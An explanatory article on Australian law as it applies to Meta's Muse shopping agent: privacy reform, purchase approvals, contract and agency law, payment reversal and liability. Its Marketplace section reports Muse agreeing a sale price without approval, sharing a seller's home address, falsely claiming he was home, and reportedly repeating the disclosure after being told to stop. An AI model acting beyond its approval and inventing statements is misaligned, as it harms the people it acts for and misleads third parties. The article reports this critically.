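Some of the changes would favour companies. The draft would remove the express duty to collect information directly from the person where practicable, and the consent rule for unexpected secondary uses. People would have to rely on the fair and reasonable test for protection instead. Because no single factor in that test would be decisive, a company with good lawyers would have a lot of room to argue that its practices comply.

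In *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's portfolio, 2026), Attorney-General Michelle Rowland presented the package as a response to AI and wearable devices. But the privacy proposals would apply to chatbots and agents through general rules, not a special regime. For AI companies in particular, the government plans a separate digital duty of care that would require them to build in safety and deal with likely dangers in advance, Carolino (2026) reported in July in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*.

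### Complaints, penalties and the Cambridge Analytica case

Someone who thinks Meta has misused their information normally has to complain to the company first and can then go to the OAIC. The regulator can try to settle the complaint, investigate it, or make a determination that requires Meta to change what it does or pay compensation. If Meta does not comply, the complainant or the regulator can ask a court to enforce the determination. Individuals have no general right to sue for compensation over a breach of the APPs, which is one reason the tort matters. Complainants may also have to wait, since the OAIC (2026) reported growing demand in October. The government wants to give companies 60 days to answer complaints. It also wants to let the OAIC require practical help with investigations, such as access to a company's systems, which would be useful for examining an agent like Muse.

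The regulator can also ask the Federal Court for penalties. The maximum for a serious breach by a company is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit it gained (or 30% of its adjusted turnover for the period, if the court can't work out the benefit). Actual penalties have been much smaller. In October 2025, in the first such case under the Act, the court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a cyberattack that exposed the data of more than 223,000 people. The maximums were lower when that breach happened.

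Meta's record with the OAIC is the best guide to how long redress can take. In 2014 and 2015, a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who installed it and their friends, and some Facebook data later went to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The OAIC says that about 53 people in Australia installed the quiz and that it put the data of about 311,000 Australians at risk. Nearly all of them were friends who had never agreed to anything, so the case closely parallels Priya's.

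The OAIC began investigating in 2018 and sued in March 2020, alleging that Facebook improperly disclosed the data and failed to protect it. The company spent about three years disputing whether the court could hear the case against its American parent. It settled in December 2024, agreeing to a A$50 million payment programme without admitting liability. People could not apply for payments until June 2025, about ten years after the quiz stopped collecting their data. The law on foreign companies is now clearer, which should prevent some of that delay, but a Muse user or a user's friend would be unwise to count on quick compensation.

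The OAIC does not appear to have commented publicly on Muse, though its 2024 guidance on AI also applies to agents. Its British counterpart, the ICO, has commented. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), it told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, and Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

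## How Muse makes a purchase and where it can go wrong

Suppose Leah, who lives in Brisbane, asks Muse to buy a bike helmet for her eight-year-old son. She wants to spend no more than A$90 and needs it by Saturday, his birthday. Several parties then act in turn, and each step should leave a record that could help explain what went wrong.

| Step | Who acts | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Leah | Her message in the chat |
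| Search and comparison | Muse, while Sentinel checks its outgoing actions | Muse's activity log |
| Choice of seller | Muse, or Leah if she picks from a shortlist | Activity log and chat |
| Approval request | Muse prepares the order, Sentinel refers it to Leah, and she allows or denies it | Chat and activity log |
| Payment | Stripe Link or Shop Pay submits it, and the card issuer accepts or declines it | Payment receipt and card statement |
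| Order confirmation | The shop | Order number and confirmation email |
| Cancellation or refund | Leah or Muse asks, the shop responds, and the card issuer credits any refund | The shop's reply and card statement |

### Finding the helmet

Leah hasn't mentioned a size, so Muse has to ask her or work it out, perhaps from its notes about her son. Muse can keep searching after she closes the app.

According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the app's code at the American launch, found that Muse looks for products in two ways. It can use the Shopify Catalog, a structured list of products from shops that use Shopify's software. He considered this method exact. It can also browse shops' websites, which works almost anywhere but is slow and fragile.

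Muse can also be wrong because its source is out of date. *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (Koh, 2026) reports that Muse recommended a recently closed restaurant in a Straits Times test because Google still listed the old details. A shop's page could likewise still list delivery by Friday after the helmets have sold out.

Leah can watch Muse's browser, take it over or stop the task, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). These controls help if she suspects a problem, but people who want to watch the whole search may as well do the search themselves.

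Some companies refuse to deal with agents, so Muse can't compare every seller. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site. Koh also named Delta Air Lines, the American rail company Amtrak and the bank JPMorgan Chase among those blocking outside agents, and attributed the refusals to security concerns and commercial conflicts of interest.

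Brent W Peterson, who writes about shopping by AI agents, said in a comment quoted by PPC Land that to merchants, an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". Visa, Mastercard and American Express are promoting rival systems for making agents' payments trustworthy, according to Forkast. A shop that can't recognise a legitimate agent may still turn it away.

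Other retailers are more open to agents. Walmart plans to let customers create separate profiles for their agents, which would also make it clearer who placed an order. In Australia, Kogan's Karl Winther told Dynamic Business that comparison shopping by agents suits the company because it wins customers that way. Because some retailers refuse agents, the cheapest helmet Muse finds for Leah may not be the cheapest on sale, and she may not know which shops it missed.

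### What Leah approves

Meta requires Muse to get a separate approval from the user before each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, GeekRadar reported. Once the order is ready, the request appears in the chat with buttons to allow or deny it.

Stripe, the payments company that runs Link, says users approve the "transaction total". Neither its announcement nor Meta's specifies what else the approval request must show. The request presumably names the product, but it may not include the size, seller, delivery date or refund terms, so Leah could approve the correct total for a helmet that doesn't fit.

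Meta made the buttons a fixed part of the app, which should stop Muse from treating a vague reply as a yes. The buttons don't guarantee that the description of the order is accurate. Leah can also decline Muse's checkout options and finish on the shop's own website, where she can read the full order and the terms. This takes longer but is sensible for anything expensive or hard to return.

Approval also depends on people reading what they approve. Techlicious noted that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, approved 93% of its permission requests, and that Anthropic linked this rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Most of those requests may have warranted approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. People may also check a card charge more carefully than a coding tool's request. Still, Leah is using Muse to save time, so she may well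 check the price and little else.

### What the single-use card prevents

The payment method depends on the shop. At more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse can pay with a method the customer has already saved, according to Stripe. At other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase. Shop Pay uses payment and delivery details the shopper has stored with Shopify. Stripe's description covers the service for American customers, but Meta lists both Link and Shop Pay for Australia.

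So Muse may not use a single-use card for every purchase. When it does, a charge above the amount Leah approved should fail. For example, if she approves A$85 and the shop then adds postage, it should not be able to charge A$97. The card number should also be useless to a thief who later steals it from the shop, and the shop should not be able to use it for a subscription Leah never wanted.

But a payment within the limit will go through even if the helmet is the wrong size or will arrive after Saturday, or if the seller is unreliable or refuses returns.

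### Bookings with nothing to pay at first

In Australia, Muse can reserve restaurant tables through OpenTable. A booking that is free when Muse makes it can cost money later, because some restaurants charge customers who don't turn up and some hotel rooms are free to cancel only until a certain date.

Meta's promise of approval for every purchase does not clearly cover these bookings. Its examples of sensitive actions are emails and purchases, not free reservations. According to PPC Land, Muse stops at actions that are hard to undo, but that rule doesn't clearly cover the bookings either, because a table that is easy to cancel on Monday may be impossible to cancel without a fee by Friday night.

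Users should therefore assume that Muse might make a free booking without separate approval. They can tell it to show them the cancellation terms first, but an instruction protects them less than a control that Muse cannot bypass.

Some restaurants require a card to hold a table and charge a fee if the customer doesn't turn up. If nothing is due at booking, the total the user approves will not show this fee. A single-use card with a zero limit might also prevent the restaurant from charging it, in which case the restaurant could reject the booking or bill the customer another way.

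Muse may also fail to cancel a booking in time. In the Straits Times test, it made a restaurant reservation easily but couldn't cancel it, because it tried to log in to a nonexistent account on the booking site Chope. If there is a cancellation fee, it is safer to get confirmation from the restaurant or hotel itself, not just from Muse.

### Confirmation and refunds

Leah can compare the order confirmation, which comes from the shop rather than Muse, with her request while there may still be time to cancel. Muse can also read the confirmation if she has connected her inbox, but if it misunderstood the request, it may not notice the mistake.

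If the helmet is wrong, Leah or Muse has to ask the shop for a return. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* makes the business responsible for returns and refunds, except under separate terms for goods "Sold Through Link". Shops usually refund the card they charged, so if the purchase was made with a single-use card, Stripe presumably has to pass the refund on to Leah's real payment method.

Meta also advertises Link's purchase protections for Muse. Eligible purchases get free returns, a return guarantee, and cover for later price cuts and for goods that go missing or get damaged. But PPC Land found that Link's help page gave the limits in pounds, including £250 for no-fee returns, and carried a notice that the feature was unavailable in the reader's region. Australians may want to check that they qualify before relying on this cover.

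### Four kinds of error

An unwanted purchase can have several causes, which the records may help to tell apart. The cause can affect who bears the loss.

The user's instruction may be wrong. If Leah asks for delivery by Sunday when the birthday is on Saturday, the helmet can arrive late even if Muse follows her request exactly. Her chat message would show the mistake.

Muse may misunderstand a correct instruction. Leah might ask for a child's helmet and get an adult one. The order wouldn't match her message, but if the approval request showed "adult", she would also have had a chance to catch the error. Some cases will be harder to classify. Leah never gave a size, so she and Muse could share the blame if the helmet doesn't fit.

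The approval request may misdescribe the deal, for example by listing free returns when the shop's terms rule them out, so even a careful user could be misled. Leah would then need to show what she saw when she approved the purchase. Meta promises a complete audit trail, but a screenshot is a sensible precaution for an expensive purchase.

Finally, Muse may act without the user's approval. This should be less likely for purchases, because Link asks the user to approve each total. The risk seems greater for actions that need no payment, such as making a free booking or agreeing to a private seller's price by message.

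### The Marketplace sale

The best-known example of Muse making a deal its user didn't expect was a sale. On a Saturday in late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace, where he was selling a keyboard.

A buyer named Usman asked if the item was still available and got an immediate yes from Robb's account. Muse agreed a price, which Robb later called a lowball, and sent Usman the address. Usman went there that evening with his wife and daughter, still believing he was dealing with Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relayed the Guardian's reporting.

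Usman reached the building at about 9.15 pm. Twelve minutes later Muse messaged him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. Usman left at 9.38 pm and gave Robb a negative rating. These times come from Muse's account, in a screenshot that Robb shared. The Guardian, which reviewed messages from the exchange, also reported a wait of about 20 minutes. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Robb and Usman later made amends.

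Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse reply without asking each time. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he learned after examining the activity with Meta that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

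Meta's David Singleton first said the company had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. After its review, Meta found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said the company planned to make the Marketplace permission request clearer.

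Meta's finding and Robb's complaint can both be right, because Robb had given Muse general permission to send messages but had not approved this price or this visit. The case is therefore closest to Muse acting without approval, and the main cause seems to have been a poorly explained permission. Meta's finding does not excuse the message that Robb was at home, because permission to answer a buyer does not cover making things up.

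Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* added that Robb told Muse to stop sharing his address, but Muse shared it again when he tested it with friends. This is Robb's own account, but if it is accurate, his later instruction did not override the earlier permission.

"Allow Always" should not let Muse spend money without asking again, because each payment needs its own approval. But an agent with permission to send messages could offer a Marketplace seller A$200 for a second-hand bike before any payment request appears. Contract law determines whether that offer binds the user.

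### Whether people trust agents with their money

Respondents to a Vogue Business survey were more open to an AI that helps them shop than to one that buys for them. Only 31% said they would outsource their shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and purchase history, and 72% said they would not share their card details, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026).

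That preference fits Meta's promise to leave the final decision to the user, but the survey is an imperfect guide to Muse. Most respondents had never bought clothes or cosmetics with AI's help, so many were presumably judging something they had not tried. Some people who enjoy choosing clothes would also happily let software find a phone charger. The question about card details applies poorly to Muse, which can pay without access to them.

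Sataua's summary of the results gives neither the number of respondents nor their countries, so it is unclear whether the percentages apply to Australians. Forkast reported that 75% of users were uncomfortable with agents handling their money. That figure is consistent with those results, but its reliability is hard to judge without the survey question and details of the sample.

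## Who is bound by the purchase and who can recover the money

Suppose the helmet Muse buys for Leah's son is an adult size. Who bears the cost depends on whether Leah has a contract with the shop, whether she can get the payment reversed, and whether Meta has to compensate her. These questions are separate, so Leah could win a payment dispute and still owe the shop the price, or be bound by the contract but have a good claim against Meta.

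No Australian court appears to have decided any of these questions for a personal AI agent, so for now the answers have to come from older rules about people, machines and bank cards.

### Why Muse is not an agent in the legal sense

In law, an agent is a person who can create legal relations between someone else, called the principal, and a third party. The High Court described agency this way in *International Harvester v Carrigan's Hazeldene Pastoral* (1958). A company counts as a person for this purpose, but software doesn't, because it can't own anything, be sued or agree to take on duties.

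If Leah sent a human assistant to the shop and he bought something she hadn't authorised, the shop could sue him for claiming authority he didn't have, and Leah could sue him for ignoring her instructions. Nobody can sue Muse, so the loss has to fall on Leah, the shop, Meta or one of the payment companies.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, as The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) recounts. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay for the chatbot's bad advice. An Australian court would very likely reject the argument too. But Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline on the airline's own website, whereas Muse acts for Leah on a machine that Meta runs, so the case doesn't settle whether Leah or Meta should answer for Muse.

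### Treating Muse as Leah's tool

The simplest way to bind Leah is to treat Muse as a tool, so that whatever it sends in her name counts as hers. Courts have treated simpler machines this way for decades. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held that a car park had made a contract with a driver through an automatic ticket machine. No employee knew the driver was there, but the company had installed the machine for customers to use.

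Under Australian contract law, whether someone is bound also depends on what each side's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, not on what they privately intended. The shop receives an order for an adult helmet with Leah's name, address and payment, and has no reason to suspect that she wanted a child's helmet. On this approach she is bound, even if she never read the approval request properly.

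Leah may have a short time to back out. A shop's website usually only invites customers to make offers, which is also the default rule in the Electronic Transactions Act 1999. In that case, the order Muse sends is Leah's offer, and she can withdraw it until the shop accepts. Some shops accept when they confirm the order and others only when they send the goods, so she has a better chance of withdrawing in time if she cancels as soon as she notices the mistake.

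Muse may also agree to terms that Leah never sees, such as a restaurant's A$50 no-show fee. A court would usually ask whether the restaurant did enough to bring the fee to the customer's attention before the booking. In *Thornton* the car park failed that test because the driver could read its conditions only after the machine had issued his ticket. A restaurant that shows the fee plainly on its booking page has a much better case, since it can't know that only software read the page. Leah could still challenge a fee that was out of all proportion to the restaurant's legitimate interests, because Australian courts don't enforce penalties.

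The weakness of the tool approach is that Leah has so little control over Muse. Meta writes its instructions, runs it and can change how it behaves overnight, so it is harder to hold Leah responsible for Muse's mistakes than to hold a driver responsible for misjudging a corner. That seems a good reason to give her a claim against Meta, but a weaker reason to deny the shop its sale, because the shop had even less control over Muse than she did.

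### Borrowing the rules of authority

A court could instead ask what a human assistant in Muse's position would have had authority to do. This would only be an analogy, since Muse can't be a legal agent, but it would take more account of what Leah allowed.

Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions. Leah asked for a child's helmet for no more than A$90. If the approval request said "adult" and she approved it, she authorised that purchase, even if she was careless. If it said "child" and Muse then ordered an adult helmet, she did not authorise the purchase.

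The shop could still rely on apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent is authorised to act. That appearance has to come from the principal, here Leah, because an agent can't create authority just by claiming to have it. Leah connected her payment method and let Muse place orders in her name. A court could well find that this conduct represented to shops that they could treat those orders as hers.

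*Williams Group Australia v Crocker* (2016) shows the limits of that reasoning. Someone used a company's electronic signing system to put a director's signature on a guarantee without his knowledge. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the guarantee did not bind him. Letting the company set up his signature in the system was not a representation to the supplier that anyone who used it had his authority.

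Leah would be in a similar position if an attacker took over her Muse and placed an order. Her position is weaker if Muse itself goes wrong, because she deliberately set it up to deal with sellers. Even if she wasn't bound at first, she could become bound by adopting the purchase later, for example by keeping and using the helmet once she knew what had happened.

The two approaches differ most when the user has given Muse only a general permission. Suppose a user has chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, Muse offers A$200 for a second-hand bike, and the seller accepts. If Muse is a tool, the offer is the user's. Under the authority approach, permission to answer messages may not include permission to agree on a price. But the seller sees only messages from the user's account, as the buyer did in the Toronto keyboard sale, so an Australian seller could make a good case that Muse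 had apparent authority.

The user is probably bound to buy the bike, unless the messages read as a provisional deal that depended on inspecting it first. Damages for backing out would usually be small, because the seller can resell the bike and claim only the difference in price. The answer could change if Meta clearly labelled such messages as written by Muse and not yet approved by its user, because a seller who had read that label could hardly say that the user seemed to have agreed.

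Authority seems the better of the two approaches for an agent whose permissions vary, because it separates a purchase that the user approved from one that nobody approved. In most ordinary purchases, the choice between them makes no difference. Leah approved the order and the shop accepted it without question, so she is bound under either approach.

### What the Electronic Transactions Act adds

The Electronic Transactions Act 1999 is the federal law on dealing electronically, and the states and territories have their own versions with similar provisions. The state version will often be more relevant to a private contract.

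Section 15C of the federal Act covers automated message systems, which are programs that start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. A contract that such a system makes with a person, or with another such system, is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did. Muse fits the definition when it answers messages under a general permission. It fits less well when Leah approves an order, but the section isn't needed then because a person has reviewed the deal.

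The provision stops Leah from arguing that her contract is void just because two computers made it. It doesn't identify the parties to that contract, so the court still has to choose between the tool and authority approaches.

Section 15 comes closer to answering that. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, an electronic communication binds its apparent sender only if she sent it or someone sent it with her authority. It also preserves the ordinary rules on actual and apparent authority. The federal version applies only for the purposes of federal laws, but the state versions extend the rule to unwritten law, which includes most of contract law. No version defines what it means for software to send a message with someone's authority.

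The words "unless the two sides agree otherwise" could become important if shops start covering AI agents in their terms. Unity, which makes software for building video games, already does. Its terms make customers responsible for any AI agent that buys through their account, and treat the agent's breaches as the customer's. Unity has no connection with Muse, but a shop with a similar clause could rely on it if a customer said she never approved an order. Consumer law would determine whether such a clause was fair to the customer.

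Platform rules can also help the user. According to PPC Land, Shopify requires agents that buy on someone's behalf to include human review. If Muse skipped that step, a shop might agree to cancel the order, although a breach of Shopify's policy would not automatically undo the contract.

### Whether a software mistake is an input error

Section 15D lets a natural person withdraw the part of an electronic communication that contains an input error, such as a typing mistake. This right applies only if the person made the error in a communication with another party's automated system and the system gave no opportunity to correct it. The person must also notify the other party as soon as possible after learning of the error, and must not have received any material benefit from the goods or services.

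The section was plainly written for someone who types 11 instead of 1 into a web form. If Leah asks for a child's helmet and Muse orders an adult one, the mistake is Muse's, and Muse is not a natural person. Leah could use the tool approach to argue that Muse was only a tool, like her keyboard, so its error was hers. But that stretches the wording a long way, because she typed exactly what she meant.

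A mistake in Leah's own instruction fits the section better, because a person made it. But she made it in a message to Muse, and the section covers messages to the other party's system, in this case the shop's. A court might treat her instruction and the resulting order as one communication, though nothing in the section suggests that it should.

Even then, Leah would face another obstacle. Most online checkouts show the order before the customer pays, which gives an opportunity to correct it. Only Muse may have seen that page, but the shop would say that it offered the opportunity and wasn't responsible for how she chose to shop.

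The remedy is also limited, because withdrawing part of a communication does not in itself cancel the contract. The Act leaves the consequences of withdrawal to the general law. If Leah withdrew the word "adult", the order would no longer specify a helmet size, and the parties could dispute whether it was still an order. The section is unlikely to help many Muse users.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, addresses unexpected software actions more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. An optional provision covers actions that the system's user could not reasonably have expected. The other party may not rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This would help Leah if the agent placed an absurd order, but not if it made an ordinary-looking mistake. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and Australia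 does not appear to have enacted this one.

### Quoine v B2C2 and contracts made by programs

The leading case on mistakes in contracts made by computer programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software.

In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and its list of available orders nearly emptied. B2C2's program had a fallback price for that situation of 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency), roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system then automatically closed out some other customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at about that price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

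Quoine argued that the trades were void because the other customers would never knowingly have paid so much, and B2C2 must have known that. But no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted when only programs were involved.

The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so each did only what its programmer had written it to do. Four of the five judges therefore considered what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not expected it to trade with anyone who was mistaken about the price, nor set the fallback price to take advantage of such a person. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them.

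Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance's test is easier to apply to modern AI because it doesn't require working out what the programmer intended.

*Quoine* does not bind Australian courts, though they may find it persuasive, partly because the majority included Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia. But an Australian court would start from *Taylor v Johnson* (1983), in which a landowner agreed to sell about ten acres for A$15,000, believing the price was A$15,000 an acre. The High Court let her out of the contract because the buyer had realised she was probably mistaken about the price and had deliberately kept her from finding out.

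The majority's reasoning fits Muse poorly. Muse runs on a language model, and nobody at Meta programmed it to order an adult helmet, so looking for the programmer's intention would not help. In Leah's case, though, the buyer's side made the mistake, so the question is what the shop knew. Its checkout is probably a simple program of the kind the court had in mind in *Quoine*, and whoever wrote it had no plan to exploit AI agents' mistakes.

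Leah would therefore lose on the majority's approach, and probably on Mance's, because an order for one adult helmet doesn't look like a mistake. But a reasonable shopkeeper who saw an order for 85 helmets to a suburban house would suspect one. Under *Taylor v Johnson*, a court could set the contract aside if the shop noticed the mistake and rushed the order out without telling her.

### Reversing a payment that Leah approved

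The ePayments Code, administered by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, sets rules for electronic payments in Australia. It binds the payment providers that have signed up, including most banks. Its main protection covers unauthorised transactions, which are broadly payments made without the account holder's knowledge and consent.

A purchase that Leah approved is not unauthorised, even if it was the wrong one, because she knew about the payment and agreed to it. The Code covers the payment, not the quality of the bargain. The 2022 version made clear that its rules on unauthorised transactions don't protect customers who make a payment themselves because a scammer has tricked them. If Muse described the helmet wrongly, Leah could argue that she agreed to pay for a child's helmet and never consented to buying an adult's. But since the rules don't protect a customer whom a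 scammer deliberately tricked, they probably don't protect one misled by an honest mistake by Muse.

The Code also has a process for mistaken internet payments, but it covers money sent to the wrong account number, so it does not help someone who bought the wrong thing from the shop they meant to pay.

A chargeback may help more. Under the card schemes' rules, the customer's bank can reverse a disputed payment and take the money back through the merchant's bank. The grounds include goods that never arrive, goods that don't match their description and refunds that the merchant promised but didn't pay. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence, and time limits apply, often around 120 days. A customer has no general legal right to a chargeback and has to persuade her bank to ask for one.

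Leah's claim depends on how the shop described the goods, not on how Muse did. She has a strong claim if the listing said "child's helmet" and an adult one arrived, but almost none if the listing said "adult", because the shop then sent exactly what Muse ordered. If the shop promised the helmet for Friday and it arrives on Monday, her claim is between those two in strength, and she would normally have to offer to send the helmet back.

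The single-use card may complicate this, because Leah's bank might see a payment to Link rather than to the shop. She may then have to start the dispute with Stripe. She should keep both the order confirmation and the card statement, because her bank will need to connect the two.

Link's terms generally leave refunds to the shop, so a buyer's best chance of a refund on an unworn helmet in the wrong size is the shop's returns policy. Link's purchase protections could also help, but it is unclear whether they cover Australians. The help page that PPC Land examined listed limits of £500 for damage, loss and theft, £500 for price drops and £1,000 for a refund guarantee. Cover Genius, an outside insurance business, decides who is eligible. Meta promised a "return guarantee", which may not be the same as the refund guarantee.

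### Reversing a payment that nobody approved

Suppose Muse buys the helmet after Leah has tapped the button to refuse the purchase. Meta's system should prevent this, but a software fault or an attack could still cause an unapproved payment. In one of the checkout modes that PPC Land described, Muse types card details straight into the shop's form, so Meta's own controls may be the only check on the payment at that point.

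Leah would say that she neither knew of the payment nor consented to it, which is close to the Code's test. Her bank could reply that she agreed in advance by giving Muse a way to pay, but that argument is weak if Muse was supposed to ask each time and she refused. Or the bank could adopt the tool approach and say that Leah made the payment herself, using software. The Code's rules on unauthorised transactions don't apply to payments that users make themselves.

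The second reply is harder to answer because it relies on the same argument that binds her to the shop. But a court could accept that argument in contract and reject it under the Code. Contract law protects a shop that relied on appearances, whereas the Code was designed to protect customers from payments they didn't agree to. It would be odd if a customer who had expressly refused a purchase had less protection than one whose card was stolen. Neither the courts nor the financial ombudsman appears to have settled the point.

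If the payment is unauthorised, the customer owes nothing under the Code where it is clear that she didn't contribute to the loss. The bank can make her bear more than a limited amount only if it proves that she probably did contribute, for example through fraud, by delaying her report or by failing to protect a pass code. If the payment needed a pass code and the bank can't prove that she contributed, her share is generally capped at A$150.

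The main risk for Muse users is disclosing a pass code, which the Code tells customers not to do, even to family and friends. A PIN or an internet banking password counts as a pass code, but the security number printed on a card does not. So saving a card in Link shouldn't count against Leah, but typing her banking password into Muse's browser might. Meta would say that the agent never sees the password, but her bank could reply that she had still given it to Meta. The Code makes an exception for services that the bank promotes or authorises, so it would be sensible to ask the bank before connecting an account.

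The bank can also seek a chargeback for fraud. If it authenticated the payment, for instance by sending Leah a code, the card schemes' rules often leave the loss with the bank instead of the shop. The Code stops a bank from charging a customer more than she would have owed if the bank had used its chargeback rights in time.

Leah should report the payment to both her bank and Link straight away, and save the record of her refusal. If the bank turns her down, she can complain for free to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the ombudsman for banks and other financial firms. But reversing a payment doesn't cancel a contract. If Leah was bound to buy, the shop can still ask for the price or for the helmet back, though few shops would go to court over A$85.

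### What Meta's terms might provide

Leah would naturally look to her contract with Meta for compensation, but the Muse terms that apply in Australia are unconfirmed. The unconfirmed points include who is responsible for the agent's acts, which warranties Meta disclaims, whether it caps its liability, and which country's law and courts apply. Another country's version is not a safe guide, because Meta has already changed the terms for one market.

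That market is Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, talked to Meta for several weeks before the launch on 24 November. CMA (2026) reports that Meta then changed its terms "to make them fairer for consumers". The regulator doesn't identify the changed clauses, so its statement can't be used to compare the current British terms with the American ones. The regulator says terms should match the marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Its statement doesn't indicate that Australians got the same changes.

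Meta's terms for other products differ in how much liability they place on users. Its general terms of service offer its products "as is" and exclude liability for indirect losses as far as the law permits, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that users of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought, are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. If Muse had a similar clause, Leah would have to pay for Meta's mistakes as well as her own, unless the law overrode the clause.

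But Meta's *Australia Addendum* to the terms of one of its business services is much more generous. It preserves Meta's full liability for negligence, fraud and wilful misconduct, and sends disputes to Australian courts. Meta can therefore write terms for Australia that differ sharply from its usual ones, though the addendum doesn't show that it has done so for Muse.

A cap on liability could matter as much as a disclaimer. The AI Downside gives the example of Anthropic, which ties its cap partly to the fees a customer has paid. If a cap were based only on fees, someone on a free plan could recover nothing. The clause that sets where disputes are heard matters too, since hardly anyone would sue in California over a helmet. In Queensland, Leah could take a small consumer claim to the state's civil tribunal, if the terms and the law allow it.

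Australians who want to know their rights and liabilities should read and save the terms Meta shows them at sign-up, because the company may change those terms later.

### What Leah could claim from Meta

Leah's best argument is that Meta promised a service and delivered it carelessly. A contract to provide a service normally includes an implied promise to use reasonable care, unless its terms exclude that promise. One wrong helmet wouldn't prove carelessness, because a careful company can still produce an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. Her case would be much stronger with evidence that Meta knew of the fault and released Muse anyway, or with a record showing that Muse ignored her refusal.

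Leah could also sue in negligence, which doesn't depend on the contract. But Australian courts are cautious about claims for purely financial loss, and they consider, among other things, whether the person could have protected herself. Meta would argue that Leah could have avoided the loss by reading one line in the approval request. Her claim is much stronger if the request described the helmet inaccurately, because reading it wouldn't have protected her.

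A more ambitious argument is that Meta itself is Leah's legal agent. Meta is a company, so it can be an agent even though Muse can't, and it runs the software that buys things for her. A legal agent has to follow instructions, take care and put the principal's interests first. It also can't take a secret commission from a seller, so this argument would matter more if Meta earned money from what Muse buys.

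Meta would argue that it supplies software and never agreed to act for anyone. That is probably the better view for now, because each user directs their own Muse and approves its purchases. But a court would look at the substance of the arrangement as well as how the terms describe it. Meta advertises an agent that can negotiate on people's behalf, and the more that agent decides without asking them, the harder it will be to treat Meta as only a software supplier.

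Even a successful claim might recover little. Leah would have to take reasonable steps to limit her loss, such as returning the helmet. She might then recover the postage and the extra cost of buying another one in a hurry. A holiday booked for the wrong week could cause a larger loss, because flights and hotels may be non-refundable. In *Baltic Shipping v Dillon* (1993), the High Court accepted that a passenger on a cruise ship that sank could claim for disappointment, because the cruise line had promised her a pleasant holiday. Meta promises something closer to a booking service, so its users probably could not claim for disappointment over a spoiled trip.

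### Who bears which loss

The table shows the probable position before consumer law applies, assuming no special term in Meta's or the shop's contract changes the result.

| Party | Losses it probably bears | How it might pass them on |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Approved purchases that turn out to be wrong, valid cancellation fees, and deals Muse makes under a general permission | The shop's returns policy, purchase protection if the user is eligible, or a claim against Meta |
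| The shop | Goods that never arrive or don't match the listing, and some fraudulent payments | Contesting the chargeback, or claiming the price from a user who is bound |
| A private seller | Lost time, and a lower resale price if the user backs out | A claim against the user for the difference |
| The user's bank | Unauthorised payments, apart from any share the user owes under the ePayments Code | A chargeback, or proof that the user contributed to the loss |
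| Stripe | Refunds it owes on goods "Sold Through Link" | Its own agreements with sellers |
| Meta | Nothing automatically, but compensation if the user proves a breach of contract or negligence | Disclaimers or a cap in its terms, if they are valid |

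## What Australian consumer law adds

The Australian Consumer Law (ACL) is the national law on misleading conduct, unfair contract terms and the quality of goods and services. Parts of it override contracts, so Leah may have rights that neither the shop nor Meta agreed to give her. The shop sells her a helmet and Meta provides the agent that chose it, so she has to work out which company failed. No Australian court appears to have applied the ACL to a personal AI agent.

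### What the shop owes Leah

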